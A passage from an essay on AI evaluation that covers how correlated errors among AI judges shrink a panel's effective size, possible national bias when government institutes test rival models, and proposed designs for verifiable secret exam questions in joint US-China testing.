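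effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine AI judges from seven developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth

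9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps. A hundred would be equivalent to 2.5 independent judges, and no number of them could reach 2.6. The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, a Qwen model. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

Panels of people do better than panels of AI models. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. This may be somewhat too high because the correct answers came from the same pool of annotators, but adding a few human graders to an AI panel could still help more than adding several more AI models.

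The strongest judges may be the least independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together gave only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The cause isn't clear. Hard questions don't seem to explain much of the correlation, which hardly changed when the researchers controlled for how hard a group of weaker judges had found each question.

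In both studies, models from different companies were not necessarily independent. Leading models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as Google's models were with one another (0.40). In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and one paired France's Mistral with China's DeepSeek. A panel with judges from three countries may therefore provide little more than two independent opinions.

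Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between leading models and small open-weight ones (0.07). Adding five small judges to six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone, because independent judges help less if they are often wrong.

Overlapping errors can also make a ranking look more certain than it is. Ten judges who each compare two models on 100 questions produce 1,000 votes, but not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. Hossain and colleagues drew many such samples from one of their datasets. They found a statistically significant winner in 79% of the samples when they treated every vote as independent, but in only 52% when they treated each question as one observation. Publishers of close rankings should treat each question as one observation.

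None of these figures measures national bias, because an error here means missing the right answer on one item, regardless of who wrote it. A panel's shared preference for American models would remain even if its judges' other errors were unrelated.

### National institutes on one panel

Governments can form mixed panels too, but trimming the results would be a mistake if most of the members are allies. Suppose five institutes from allied countries put the American lead at 8, 9, 9, 9 and 10 points, and a Chinese institute puts it at 2. The plain mean is 7.8. The trimmed mean, which drops the 2 and the 10, is 8.75. If the true lead is 6, trimming has removed the only figure that brought the mean closer to it. Trimming assumes that the outlier is the biased result, which is reasonable only if the panel is balanced.

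The most prominent joint test so far involved only two evaluators, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and the best American models got to step 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting faults in a web browser's software, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level of control, which the best models reached on about 20.

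The two institutes call their results preliminary and disclose several limits. They tested only cybersecurity, and because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, they ran only some of their tests on it. Its overall score comes from the 41 browser tasks alone, while other models' scores come from more tasks. As in CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, the closed American models ran with their safeguards switched off.

The more important omission for the question of origin is that UK AISI and CAISI present every result as their joint work and don't say who ran which part. Nobody can therefore compare a British measurement of a model with an American one, which would make having two evaluators informative. The assessment names no Chinese participant. With gaps this large, a modest bias would be unlikely to change the order, but it could change the size of the lead that newspapers quote.

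A British institute has less at stake than an American one in a contest between American and Chinese models. But it isn't obviously neutral, since Britain and the United States are close allies and their institutes share methods, and perhaps blind spots. The American institute, CAISI, doesn't claim to be neutral. In February, CAISI (2026) said that within the international network of AI institutes it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for rigorous measurement.

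That network has more experience of sharing the work. For its third joint exercise, on AI agents, UK AISI lists participants from nine members, including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and France but not the United States or China. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes another exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, on how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

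These exercises were meant to improve testing methods, not to rank countries, but they show that institutes from several continents can run a test together. They can't show what happens when the participants are rivals. China isn't a member of the network, and Beijing would probably see a referee appointed by the network as biased toward its members.

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a line of communication for AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments' announcements didn't mention joint testing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, as EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports, but that is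 far short of letting each country evaluate the other's models. A week later, it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### Secret questions that outsiders can check

In any joint test, secrecy would conflict with checking, because a rival would have to trust held-out questions, like those in CAISI's programming test, without being able to read them.

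The two sides could each write half of the questions, on an agreed list of subjects, and publish the scores for each half separately. If the American model led by 9 points on the American half and by 3 on the Chinese half, readers would know that the choice of author changed the lead by 6 points. They wouldn't know which half was slanted, but the result would still be much more useful than two national tests with different subjects, settings and graders. Each government could leak its half to its own developers. That would widen the difference between the halves, so a sudden jump in the difference from one round to the next would suggest a leak.

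A third country, perhaps Singapore, could hold both sets of questions, run all the models under the same settings and send the answers, with the models' names removed, to graders from each side. Each side would then see every answer and mark. The third country's staff would make few choices of their own, which is probably safer than relying on their neutrality.

Open and closed models would need different treatment. The host could run DeepSeek's or Moonshot's downloadable models on its own computers without the developers seeing the questions. A closed American model normally runs on its developer's servers, so the developer could read every question as it arrived. After the first round, only the American side would know the exam. The host would have to use each question only once unless the American companies installed their models on machines it controls, which they may well refuse to do.

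Using questions only once would solve much of the secrecy problem. Before the test, the host could publish a digital fingerprint of the question file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. After the test, it could release the file so that anyone could confirm that the questions hadn't changed, read them and mark the answers again. The host would need a new exam every round. It could keep a small share of the questions secret and reuse them in the next round to link the two sets of scores, provided that closed models had run on the host's own machines.

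Some questions cannot be published, such as tasks that teach a reader to attack a real system. For these, each side could send an inspector to read a random sample. If 10 of 100 questions were faulty, an inspector who drew 20 would have about a 90% chance of seeing at least one. Inspectors would also need the full list of subjects and their weights, because an exam can favour one country even if every question is sound. Governments may not want to show a rival their best cyberattack tests, so it would be easier to start with mathematics, translation or office work.
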